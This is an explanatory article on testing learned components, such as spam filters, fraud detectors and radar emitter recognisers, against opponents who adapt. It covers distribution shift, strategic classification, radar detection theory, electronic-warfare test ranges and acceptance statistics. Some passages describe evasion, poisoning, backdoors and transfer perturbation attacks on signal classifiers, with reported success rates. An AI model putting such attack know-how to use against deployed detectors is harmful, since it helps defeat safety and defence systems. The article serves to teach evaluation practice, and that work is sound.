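# Testing machine-learning components against opponents who adapt

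## What does it mean for inputs to shift adversarially?

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Examples include many spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners, radar signal recognisers and classifiers that screen requests to language models. Somebody outside the system gains when these components fail, and that person controls the inputs. A spammer can reword the message, a fraudster can split the payment, and a radar operator can switch to another waveform. A score from before deployment may therefore be a poor guide to how well the component works in use.

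Testing a system means measuring it, and evaluating it means judging from the measurements whether it is fit for use. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system. Operational testing runs the system in conditions as close to real use as testers can arrange. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' advice to the US Air Force, associates developmental tests with held-out data and relies on operational tests to find environmental effects that degrade performance.

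Developers of a learned component normally fit its parameters to training data, use validation data to choose among candidate versions, and keep test data out of both steps, so that the test score estimates how well the component will perform on new examples. The estimate is sound if the new examples come from the same source as the test examples.

A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work and claim its test results hold. For a self-driving car, it covers roads, weather and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the self-driving case to argue that deployment conditions are part of a performance claim, so a performance figure without them is incomplete. That case has no opponent, though, and an opponent can do a lot of damage while staying inside the envelope.

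### A receiver and four modes

For example, an aircraft's receiver might pick up signals from a hostile radar. A learned component identifies the emitter (the source of the signal) from its pulses, and a match triggers a countermeasure such as jamming. The radar has four modes, each with its own pattern of pulses and frequencies. Testers know how often the radar's operators use each mode and build a test set in the same proportions. Detection probability is the chance that the receiver reports the radar when its signal is present. The numbers are illustrative.

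| Mode | Share of use | Detection probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.3960 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.98 | 0.2940 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.97 | 0.2425 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.60 | 0.0300 |
| All | 100% | | 0.9625 |

The requirement is 0.95, so the receiver passes. The radar's operators then notice that aircraft often fail to respond to mode four, so they use only that mode. Detection drops to 0.60 only because the proportions of the modes have changed. The component is unchanged, all four modes lie inside the envelope, and the testers had measured every kind of signal that now arrives.

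The operators can bring the receiver's average detection probability below 0.95 without switching completely to mode four. The other three modes together average about 0.982, so if the operators cut them back evenly, raising mode four from 5 percent of use to above roughly 8.3 percent is enough. By choosing the mix, they can put the average anywhere between 0.60 and 0.99. The lowest average that any mix of known modes can produce is the detection probability of the worst mode, so this receiver would have failed a requirement of 0.95 in each mode from the start. Even that stricter requirement covers only the modes in the test set, so if the radar has a fifth mode, the figures above give no lower bound on the probability of detecting it.

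### How test data and field data can differ

A component is tested on examples from a distribution P and used on examples from a distribution Q, where each example is an input x with its correct label y. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found half a dozen names for this in the literature, some with conflicting definitions, and sorted the cases by which part of the distribution changes.

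Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). In one of their examples, the inputs cluster around −2 and 2 in training and around −1 and 1 later, so more of them fall near the boundary between the classes. Label shift (their term is prior probability shift) changes how common each class is, but each class still produces the same kinds of input, so Q(y) ≠ P(y) but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Fraud undergoes label shift if it rises from one payment in a thousand to one in a hundred while the tricks stay the same. Concept shift changes the relation between input and label, so the same input now deserves a different label (Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)).

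The kind of shift a tester should expect depends partly on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is the main kind in computer vision, because people label images consistently. In tabular data, which many fraud detectors use, the relation between features and label often changes because the table omits relevant variables.

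The same change by the radar's operators can be given different names depending on what the receiver has to report. If it has to name the mode, the move to mode four is label shift. If it only has to report "hostile radar", that class is as common as before but the signals within it have changed, which is concept shift by the definition Moreno-Torres and colleagues give for problems where the class causes the features. The names also don't specify who caused a change or whether the cause would react to a repair. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which both parts of the distribution change at once, as rarer than the others and (in 2012) impossible to solve, but an opponent has no reason to avoid those cases.

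### Inputs that respond to the component

In adversarial distribution shift, an opponent chooses inputs in response to the component. The deployment distribution therefore depends on the deployed component f and is written Q(f). A test on stored data measures how well f performs on P, but its performance on Q(f) is what matters in use. At least three bodies of research have studied this dependence, and they assume rather different opponents.

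Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides incur penalties. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and makes the change with the smallest penalty that gets it through, provided the penalty is less than the value of delivery. They simulated the game with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence of each word separately. With the mildest of their three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words per message, the filter missed all 481, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 97 to about 83 percent because it still blocked just two legitimate messages.

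A second filter, which anticipated the spammer's strategy, missed only 93 messages under the same attack. The gain was smaller against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, where the second filter missed 164 messages and the ordinary filter missed 408. Both results rest on the generous assumptions that the simulated spammer knew every weight in the ordinary filter and that the second filter had a correct model of the spammer. The lasting contribution of Dalvi and colleagues was to explain why existing learning methods for drifting data did not cover this problem. Those methods allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

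*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) expresses the opponent's choice as a formula. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant holds an input x, may change it to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant moves to the lowest-cost accepted input if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stays put. In the paper's example, a school uses the number of books in a household to predict success, which works until parents hear of it and buy books that nobody will read. The prediction gets worse even though the parents are hardly enemies of the school.

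The formula also applies to the radar. Switching from mode one to mode four raises the operators' chance of going undetected from 0.01 to 0.40. They should switch if the resulting loss, perhaps in range or tracking accuracy, is less than 0.39 times the value to them of going undetected once.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) keeps the data's dependence on the model but does not assume a specific game. Its distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and the model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution. D(θ) and Q(f) denote the same object. Strategic classification is a special case, and so are feedback effects without an opponent. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default may charge a high interest rate as a result, which makes default more likely.

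The original map assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter when its owner deploys it. This restriction matters for testing. Radar operators who take six months to discover mode four violate it, because Q changes while f stays the same. Two later papers relax the restriction. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) lets the distribution depend on earlier classifiers and allows for groups that adapt at different speeds, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the distribution depend in any way on the full history of deployed models. The closest formal model to the four-mode example is probably the one in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), where the data are a mixture of fixed distributions whose proportions respond to the classifier's accuracy on each group.

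Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a component converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. An opponent who always uses the best available mode violates the condition on the data. Suppose that no mode is harder or more expensive to use than another, and that engineers gradually improve detection in mode four. The operators stay with it until its detection probability passes 0.97, the figure for mode three, and then they all move to mode three. A tiny change in f has shifted the whole of Q. This outcome is good for the aircraft, because the lowest detection probability among the known modes is now 0.97 and no mix of the four can bring the average below the requirement. A new mode could do so, if the operators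 were able to program one.

### Drift, small perturbations and changing tactics

The terms "shift" and "attack" cover situations that call for different tests. Natural drift is the mildest of these. The National Academies' examples are landscapes that slowly change in satellite images, dirt on a sensor, and an update to a sensor's software. Drift can hurt performance as much as an attack, but Q does not depend on f, so fresh field data remain representative after engineers replace f with an improved version f′. With an opponent, the fresh data came from Q(f) but the new version will face Q(f′), so the data start to become unrepresentative when f′ enters service.

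A small perturbation of a single input is a different problem. In the usual formulation, an attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while the correct answer stays the same. The National Academies cite a case in which altered stop signs led a classifier to report a speed limit. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that such attacks also define a distribution that depends on the model, so formally they are one form of Q(f). They differ from other forms by limiting the size of δ, which is the wrong limit for the radar. Mode four may look nothing like mode one, and its operators do not care how different the waveforms are as long as the radar still works. A receiver could withstand every small distortion of mode one and still miss mode four 40 percent of the time. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric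 regression* (2025) comes closer to the radar case by including an adversary who shifts the entire distribution of inputs within a set around the original one. The tester then has to decide how large that set should be.

An opponent who changes tactics over time responds to each new version of the component. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated this. Their spammer padded messages with words typical of legitimate mail. After retraining on the padded messages, the filter no longer counted those words as evidence that a message was legitimate, so the spammer dropped them. After the next retraining, the filter counted them as evidence again, and the spammer resumed using them. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, so a test in any one round would have measured only one of them.

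### Evasion, poisoning and threat models

The attacks described so far are all evasion, in which the opponent changes the inputs the component receives in use but leaves the component alone. In poisoning, the opponent corrupts the data from which the component learns, which changes f itself. The National Academies note that this can happen during the first training or when engineers later retrain the component on data from the field. They add that it does not always require a break-in, since camouflage and deception can contaminate data at the sensor. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the component behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the opponent. Tests on ordinary data tend to miss backdoors, and the National Academies consider it intractable to test against all possible triggers. If the opponent can also reach the test data, the test score loses its value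 as evidence.

A tester cannot examine every possible opponent, and so needs a threat model, a statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. The opponent's goal may not be obvious. Dalvi and colleagues assumed a spammer who wants only to get messages through, but they mention opponents who try to cause false alarms, and an enemy might want an aircraft to waste its countermeasures. The opponent's abilities include the changes they can make and the attack budget, which is the limit on queries, computation, time or change to the input. In the spam simulation the budget was 20 words. The possible changes and the budget must be explicit before anyone can design an adaptive attack, which targets the particular component and defence under test.

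Researchers disagree most about how much the opponent knows. An opponent with white-box access can inspect the component's internals, while one with black-box access sees only its responses to inputs. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call earlier work's assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They study how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and give efficient methods for linear classifiers. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) also questions the assumption that agents are perfectly informed and rational, citing field evidence that people sometimes change their features in the wrong direction. In favor of assuming a well-informed opponent, Hardt and colleagues note that details of a classifier leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions.

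The last point seems strongest for the receiver, because the countermeasure is visible. Suppose the operators try each mode in ten independent encounters and count how often the aircraft fails to respond. The probability of at least two failures is about 0.95 for mode four and about 0.03 for mode three. The operators can therefore identify the weak mode with fair confidence from ten encounters per mode, without access to the software.

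## How are radars, receivers and electronic-warfare systems tested?

Long before receivers had learned components, radar engineers were designing equipment to face enemies who change tactics. They test it with a combination of detection theory, laboratory and flight trials, limits on interference, and statistical rules for acceptance. The theory comes first because the other parts use its quantities. It starts with the problem of telling a weak signal from random noise, which involves no opponent.

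### Detecting a signal in noise

A radar sends out pulses and receives their echoes. For each small region of space, called a cell, its receiver measures the returning power and chooses between two hypotheses. Under H0 the cell contains only noise, and under H1 it also contains an echo. The receiver reports a target if the measurement exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the false-alarm probability, Pfa, which is the chance that noise alone exceeds it, and the detection probability, Pd, which is the chance that the measurement exceeds it when an echo is present.

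Engineers usually settle this trade-off with the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which means they set the highest tolerable Pfa and then find the rule with the highest Pd within that limit. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2026) states in its review of detection theory, gives that rule. For a measurement y, the receiver computes the likelihood ratio Λ(y) = p(y | H1) / p(y | H0) and reports a target if the ratio is above a threshold. This works because each value of y that the receiver treats as a target adds p(y | H0) to Pfa and p(y | H1) to Pd, so accepting the values with the highest ratio first, until Pfa reaches its limit, gives the highest Pd.

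The probability of detection (Pd) and the probability of false alarm (Pfa) do not depend on how often targets appear. Label shift, a change in that frequency, affects the number of detections and false alarms in a day but not Pd or Pfa, so they are more robust measures than overall accuracy. Both can still change if the signals themselves change.

The tolerable Pfa depends on how often operators can put up with a false target. *Radar Principles*, a set of lecture slides by Levanon at Tel Aviv University, gives the example of a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second and combines ten of them before each decision, so it makes a decision every 0.01 seconds, in 3,200 cells at once. For an average of 30 seconds between false alarms, Pfa has to be 0.01 / (3,200 × 30), or about one in ten million. A Pfa of one in a million would produce a false target about every three seconds on this radar.

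The highest Pd achievable at a given Pfa depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the echo divided by the power of the noise. Engineers quote SNR in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so at 20 dB the echo has 100 times the power of the noise. For each SNR, plotting Pd against Pfa as the threshold changes gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic.

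### One echo from a fluctuating target

An aircraft reflects much more power from some angles than from others, so its echo fluctuates as it moves. Swerling (1954) derived detection probabilities for several models of this fluctuation in *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. In the model now called Swerling 1, the echo's strength is constant during each sweep of the antenna and varies independently from one sweep to the next. *Time Allocation of a Set of Radars in a Multitarget Environment* (2009) recommends this model for aircraft.

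The single-pulse case needs only a few lines of algebra. Scale the measured power so that noise alone has a mean of 1. Noise power follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeds a threshold γ is Pfa = e^(−γ). In the Swerling 1 model the amplitudes of the echo and the noise are both Gaussian. Their sum is Gaussian too, and its power is again exponential, now with a mean of 1 + SNR, where SNR is the average ratio. The chance that this power exceeds the same threshold is

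Pd = e^(−γ/(1+SNR)) = Pfa^(1/(1+SNR)).

The middle expression appears in *Radar Target Detection aided by Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces* (2021), and substituting γ = −ln Pfa gives the one on the right. For a Pfa of one in a million, γ is about 13.8. At an SNR of 20 dB, Pd is e^(−13.8/101), or about 0.87. The same formula gives points on three receiver operating characteristics:

| SNR | Pd at Pfa = 10⁻⁸ | Pd at Pfa = 10⁻⁶ | Pd at Pfa = 10⁻⁴ |
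|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 20 dB | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 30 dB | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

At 20 dB, accepting 10,000 times as many false alarms raises Pd only from 0.83 to 0.91. Increasing the signal helps far more than lowering the threshold, but fluctuation means that the last few percent of Pd require much more signal. According to USAFA ECE's *Reading — Detection Theory*, a US Air Force Academy lesson, a Pd of 0.9 at a Pfa of one in a million takes roughly 13 dB for a steady target and around 21 dB for a Swerling 1 target. The formula above agrees with the second figure. The extra 8 dB, about six times the power, is needed to detect the target on sweeps when its echo fades.

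Testers can compare their measurements with this theory's predictions. If a radar should reach 0.87 at 20 dB but reaches only 0.70 on the bench, either the radar has a fault or the model is wrong, and a few hundred echoes are enough to reveal the gap. If the measurements at 10, 20 and 30 dB all lie on the predicted curve, testers have good reason to trust the curve at 15 dB as well.

The theory covers only part of what can go wrong. Fehlner (1963) restricted the classical problem to targets whose only interference is electrical noise, and left breakdowns, clutter and targets that appear at an unexpected time or place to specialists in reliability, signal processing and tactics.

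### Thresholds that follow the clutter

The calculation also assumes a known noise power. If the noise power doubles and the threshold stays the same, Pfa rises from e^(−γ) to its square root, e^(−γ/2), so one in a million becomes one in a thousand. On Levanon's radar, the average time between false alarms would fall from 30 seconds to about a hundredth of a second. Clutter, the unwanted echoes from sea, land and rain, can easily vary by more than a factor of two within one sweep.

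Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) processing deals with this by estimating the clutter from nearby cells. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, explains the procedure. The receiver takes the cell under test and skips a few guard cells on either side, in case a large target spills into them. It adds up the power in N cells beyond the guard cells, multiplies the sum by a constant τ, and uses the result as the threshold. Then it moves along by one cell and repeats the process. If the clutter power in all these cells is independent and exponential with the same mean, then

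Pfa = (1 + τ)^(−N) and Pd = (1 + τ/(1+S))^(−N),

where S is the ratio of signal to clutter. The clutter's mean power does not appear in the formula for Pfa, because doubling it doubles both sides of the comparison. Engineers can therefore choose τ once and hold Pfa constant in light or heavy clutter.

The receiver loses some detection probability because it has to estimate the clutter from a limited number of cells. At a false-alarm probability of one in a million and a ratio of 20 dB, the detection probability falls from 0.87 with perfect knowledge of the clutter to 0.84 with 32 cells and 0.70 with eight. Weinberg calls a small, predictable loss acceptable in return for a steady false-alarm rate.

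CFAR adapts by changing its threshold from cell to cell, but the rule that sets the threshold stays the same. The same measurements always produce the same decision, and nothing carries over from earlier flights. Engineers can derive how the rule will behave under stated assumptions, then look for problems where those assumptions fail. Weinberg simulated one such case for a detector with 32 cells and a Pfa of one in 10,000. A strong second target among the neighbouring cells raised the threshold and hid the first target. For a first target at 20 dB and a second at 30 dB, his model implies that Pd drops from 0.90 to about 0.21. Pd dropped less in a variant that uses one of the highest-ranked cells instead of the sum.

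Weinberg also moved the detector across the edge of a patch of heavier clutter. Pfa first fell below its design value, then jumped above it once the cell under test was inside the patch. If the clutter there is ten times as strong and fills half of the neighbouring cells, the formulas give a Pfa of about 0.006, roughly sixty times the design value. When finer radar resolution changed the statistics of sea clutter, the older detectors either failed to hold their false-alarm rate or lost too much detection performance. These failures are serious, but each occurs when a stated assumption does not hold, so testers know which conditions to test.

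Greco, Gini and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Radars*, trace adaptive radar to the early 1960s and note that classical versions adapt only how they process received signals. Their frequency, waveform and pulse rate are set beforehand. A cognitive radar also changes what it transmits based on what it has learned from earlier echoes, so its behavior is much harder to describe with two formulas.

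### From computer model to open-air range

Electronic warfare means using radio energy to find, identify or disrupt an enemy's radars and radios, and protecting one's own from the same. NATO's handbook *Electronic Warfare Test and Evaluation* describes a series of test facilities, from computer models to instrumented flight ranges. The aircraft receiver that has to recognise a hostile radar and trigger a jammer would go through them roughly as follows.

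Engineers first model the receiver, radar, terrain and flight path to predict how soon the receiver should identify the radar. Measurement facilities then supply figures the model needs, such as the antenna's sensitivity in each direction. In a system integration laboratory, engineers connect the receiver, jammer and cockpit display on a bench and check that they exchange messages correctly.

Next, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, testers run the real receiver and jammer against simulated or replica threat radars, which send their signals by cable or through the air of a shielded room. The testers can present hundreds of emitters at once and repeat the same pulse sequence after each repair. In some facilities, the simulated radar also reacts to the jamming. For installed-system testing, they put the whole aircraft in a chamber lined with material that absorbs radio waves. A receiver that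 worked on the bench may fail here because the wing blocks an antenna or the aircraft's own radar drowns out the signal.

On the open-air range, crews fly the aircraft against real radars or close copies. The range is the only place where weather, terrain, vibration and a busy crew all affect the system together. But each flight is expensive, the range has only a few threat radars, and outsiders may be able to pick up the signals. Testers therefore compare each result with the model's prediction, correct the model where it is wrong, and use the corrected model to estimate performance in battles too large to stage. Most of the final claim about combat depends on these estimates, so if the model and the range share an error, the comparison won't reveal it and the claim will contain it too.

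Wright (1993), in *Operational Test and Evaluation of Electronic Combat Systems*, criticizes how the US Air Force tested these systems in the 1980s. The service rushed systems into use to counter a wave of new threats, and testing became largely trial and error. Developmental tests generally set one prototype against one threat radar or a few. The ranges did not represent the real threat environment, and intelligence on enemy systems was incomplete. An Air Force review that began in 1988 found that electronic-combat testing lacked the discipline of a scientific method. Wright proposed a fixed procedure of deriving the requirements, planning, running the test, processing the data, evaluating the results and reporting them. This addresses the lack of discipline but cannot fill the gaps in intelligence.

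### Threat libraries

Many receivers identify radars using a threat library, a stored list of known emitters and their signal parameters. The receiver picks up pulses from many sources, sorts them into trains that each seem to come from one source, and measures properties such as frequency, pulse width and the interval between pulses. It then searches the library for a matching entry. For illustration, an entry might cover frequencies from 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz and pulse intervals from 390 to 410 microseconds.

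Testers generate signals across the ranges in each entry, including the edges, and record whether the receiver identifies the right emitter and how long it takes. They also test pairs of emitters with overlapping entries, since mistaking a hostile radar for a civilian one, or the reverse, could be harmful. Then they repeat the tests with heavy background traffic, which makes errors in sorting pulses more likely.

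These tests establish that the receiver matches signals to its library entries correctly, but intelligence has to determine whether those entries match what the enemy will transmit. A library can therefore pass every test and still be out of date. If a radar changes its pulse interval to 430 microseconds, a receiver that relies on the entry above may label it unknown or choose the wrong emitter. The practical remedy is to reprogram the library. Analysts record the new signal, engineers write a new entry, and testers check the revised library before it goes out to the aircraft.

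### Electromagnetic compatibility

Military electronics must also work next to other electronics. The main American standard for this, MIL-STD-461, sets requirements for equipment's "emission and susceptibility characteristics" (Department of Defense, *MIL-STD-461G*). In emission tests, a laboratory measures the unwanted energy the equipment releases through its cables or into the air and compares it with a limit at each frequency. In susceptibility tests, the laboratory injects disturbances into the cables or exposes the equipment to a radio field, and watches for malfunctions.

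The current revision, MIL-STD-461H, came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced revision G of December 2015. Interference Technology's *What's New in MIL-STD-461H* advises readers to keep their copies of the older revisions, because adoption through procurement will take time. According to In Compliance's *MIL-STD-461H*, a review by a member of the standard's working group, the revision adds no requirements and mostly tightens the wording.

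Some of the changes show how much a pass can depend on small details. Laboratories measure emissions by stepping a receiver through the frequencies. With steps of half the receiver's bandwidth, a signal midway between two steps reads 1.5 dB too low, so revision H requires steps of a quarter of the bandwidth or less, which cuts the error to 0.4 dB. It also requires the probe for one injection test to go around a single cable bundle, because some laboratories had been clamping several at once to save time. Another addition forbids using measurement tolerances to judge whether equipment meets a limit. The review attributes this to suppliers and test houses exploiting loose wording. They do adapt to the standard, but they do it to pass the test, whereas an enemy wants the equipment to fail in use. The disturbances used in the tests come from a published table and stay the same however the equipment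 reacts.

### Choosing conditions and counting successes

A receiver's performance may depend on range, altitude, radar mode, jamming and background traffic, and nobody can fly every combination. Design of experiments is the branch of statistics for choosing a useful subset. Suppose a receiver identifies a radar with probability 0.95 in easy conditions, 0.90 at low altitude and 0.90 under jamming. Adding the two losses gives an estimate of 0.85 for low altitude and jamming together, but the true figure might be 0.50 if the terrain weakens the signal just enough for the jamming to cover it. Statisticians call this an interaction. Varying one factor at a time would miss it, so a test has to change both factors together.

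Five factors at two settings each give 32 combinations. Engineers can test a well-chosen 16 and still estimate the effect of each factor and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. They run the combinations in random order so that a change in the weather, for example, does not coincide with a change in altitude. They fit a curve or surface to the results and use it to predict performance at settings they did not test.

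At the end of development, the buyer must decide whether to accept a system. If it succeeds in each independent trial with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. For R = 0.95 and n = 59, this is 0.0485. If the true success rate were 95 percent or lower, a run of 59 successes would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so testers say that such a run demonstrates 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. Fifty-eight successes are not enough, since 0.95^58 is 0.051. Demonstrating 99 percent reliability at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a failure.

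The rule protects the buyer, but it makes it hard for the maker of a good system to pass. A system with a true reliability of 99 percent has only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to 93 but makes a good system much more likely to pass. Either way, the result applies to the mix of conditions in the trials. If testers draw 59 trials to match how often the radar normally uses each of its four modes, only about three will use mode four, where the receiver is weakest.

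### How current practice accounts for opponents

Radar tests routinely include trials against enemy jamming. In the simplest kind, a jammer broadcasts noise. If it raises the noise power tenfold, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB falls to 10 dB. For a radar that adjusts its threshold to keep the probability of a false alarm at one in a million, the probability of detection then falls from 0.87 to 0.28. The radar can recover the lost 10 dB by combining ten times as many pulses with their phases aligned, but it then has to look at each target for ten times as long. According to the USAFA ECE lesson, forcing a radar to look longer or accept more false alarms shortens the range at which it is a threat.

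Other jammers use deception. In one standard technique, the jammer returns a stronger copy of each radar pulse and delays each copy a little more than the last, so the radar follows the false echo away from the aircraft. Testers measure how often the radar loses its target, then repeat the trial with the radar's countermeasures switched on. On a test range, skilled crews may operate the threat radars and, within the rules of the trial, change modes during a flight as an enemy crew would.

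Armed forces also plan for an enemy who learns by observation. They keep some frequencies, waveforms and procedures, called wartime reserve modes, out of sight in peacetime because these would lose much of their value if the enemy had time to prepare for them. Testers try out their own side's reserve modes in shielded facilities, where nobody else can record the signals. The enemy presumably has reserve modes too, and these are the signals most likely to be missing from the threat library. Testers can invent plausible ones, and a receiver that copes with several of them deserves more trust than one that has faced only library entries. However, testers cannot know how closely the invented modes resemble the enemy's real ones.

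### Six assumptions between test and use

Inferring good performance in combat from good test results requires six assumptions. These are often reasonable for a conventional receiver, but learned and adaptive software can violate every one of them.

1. Testers know the set of threats. The library, the simulators and the radars on the range have to stand for whatever the enemy will transmit. Reserve modes and gaps in intelligence make this doubtful even for conventional equipment.

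2. Nobody chooses the disturbances in response to the system. Thermal noise and rain satisfy this condition. Jamming trials relax it somewhat, but the planners usually select the jamming techniques in advance, and a crew on a range has a few flights in which to find a weakness, where an enemy may have years.

3. The response is smooth between test points. Detection theory supports this for SNR, since Pd rises steadily along a known curve. For a combination of five factors the support is weaker, and comes mainly from how well the fitted surface predicts further trials.

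4. The configuration is fixed. The hardware, software and library in combat are the ones that the testers examined, and after any change engineers have to decide which tests to repeat. CFAR processing fits this assumption because its rule does not change even though its threshold does.

5. The trials are independent and representative. Fifty-nine flights past the same radar on one calm afternoon share the same weather, crew and calibration, so they carry less information than the calculation assumes.

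6. There is a clear criterion of success. Testers can easily score whether a receiver named the right radar within five seconds. Wright reports that decision-makers wanted to know how much a system contributed to the success of the mission, and that test agencies found it difficult to agree on a measure of that before the trials began.

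## Why do those test methods fail for learned and adaptive software?

A conventional radar receiver has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Engineers can still test it because they can use detection theory to reduce those inputs to a few quantities, such as the signal-to-noise ratio, and to predict performance between the points they measure. A learned component may take in the same raw signal, but nobody has a comparable theory for it.

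The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many machine-learning components. To test a system with many possible states comprehensively, testers must be able to describe the range of conditions in which it will work, interpolate between the points they test, and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning lacks the predictive theory that would justify these steps. Small changes in input can also change the output sharply, and engineers often plan to keep retraining the component, so the version in use may not be the one that was tested. The guidebook makes an exception for software that follows rules written by people, where ordinary software testing still applies. CFAR processing, which adjusts its threshold by a fixed rule, would fall under that exception.

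*T&E of Cognitive EW*, an Institute for Defense Analyses briefing (Tate, 2020), makes a similar case about cognitive electronic warfare, in which software assesses signals, chooses responses and may learn from the results. It lists five traditional sources of evidence: exhaustive testing, formal verification (mathematical proof), design of experiments, monitors that check the running system, and trained human operators. Exhaustive testing is impossible because there are too many states. Design of experiments is not enough by itself, because testers don't know all the factors that matter and can't assume a smooth response everywhere. Monitors create more behavior to test because they interact with the functions they check, and teamwork between people and machines also adds behavior to test. Tate raises no such objection to formal verification.

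These are general arguments, and they don't affect all six assumptions behind conventional testing equally.

### A known set of threats

When a signal matches no entry in a threat library, the receiver can label it unknown, and testers can read the entries to see what the library covers. An ordinary learned classifier has no entries to read, and it gives every input one of the labels from its training. The National Academies report that such models cannot robustly detect inputs from outside their training distribution. For example, a component with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold without warning. An enemy's wartime reserve mode is also missing from the training data, and the enemy decides when the receiver will encounter it. The receiver may then identify the wrong radar with high confidence.

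This assumption was already doubtful for conventional receivers, so learning mainly makes an old problem harder to see. A learned recogniser may even do better than a library on some new signals. If a radar changes its pulse interval from 400 to 430 microseconds, the recogniser may still identify it from the signal's other features, but testers would have to test this.

Tests against known emitters are still useful as long as testers report results separately for each mode. The Department of Defense also wants testers to help find gaps between the training data and the conditions of intended use. This partly replaces reading the library, but it cannot reveal a mode that nobody has recorded.

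### Disturbances that nobody chose

Testers often measure a receiver's tolerance of interference by adding random noise, but an opponent can do much more damage with the same power by choosing the shape of the interference. Suppose a component adds up 256 input values with equal-size weights, and interference moves each value up or down by the same small amount. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by √256 = 16 times the effect of one change. If an opponent chooses the directions so that every change pushes the total the same way, the total moves by 256 times that effect. Random noise would need 256 times the power (24 dB more) to do the same damage on a typical trial. Random trials would almost never reveal the problem, since the chance that one produces even half of the opponent's effect at equal power is below one in 10¹⁵.

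Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but experiments show the same pattern. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) gave an early demonstration. It tested a network that recognises a radio signal's modulation, which is the way the transmitter encodes information in the wave, on a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 types of modulation. If the attacker knew the network and the exact signal, a perturbation about as strong as the background noise was enough to make the network misclassify the signal every time. A single perturbation designed to work on any signal, with a tenth of the signal's power, cut the network's accuracy by half. Random noise of equal power did much less. The single perturbation was nearly as effective when it was computed on a different network and shifted randomly in time. However,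 Sadeghi and Larsson added it directly to the network's input and did not transmit anything.

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with stronger networks in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*. They tested nine networks that recognise types of radar jamming, using 1,000 simulated signals, 100 for each of ten types. A jammer that disguises its technique could lead the radar to misidentify a target or lose track of it. Without an attack, every network was more than 98 percent accurate and six made no errors. The attack could change each signal value by at most 5 percent of the largest recordable amplitude, which is 0.25 percent of peak power.

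Xing and colleagues computed each perturbation on one network and applied it to the other eight, so the attacker had no access to the target. The targets misclassified an average of 67 percent of the signals over the 72 pairs of networks, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method the researchers tried.

The success rate depended on the kinds of network involved. Convolutional networks examine short stretches of a signal, recurrent networks process it in order and keep a memory of earlier parts, and transformers compare all its parts with one another. The table gives the average success rate for each combination of different kinds.

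| Attacker's network | Convolutional target | Recurrent target | Transformer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | 76.9% | 52.7% |
| Recurrent | 60.1% | – | 42.6% |
| Transformer | 66.5% | 71.2% | – |

An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of network still succeeds on at least four signals in ten. But the test favours the attacker, because the attacker's networks and the targets appear to have learned from the same simulated data. A real enemy would probably have to collect its own signals and guess how the receiver's makers had labelled theirs.

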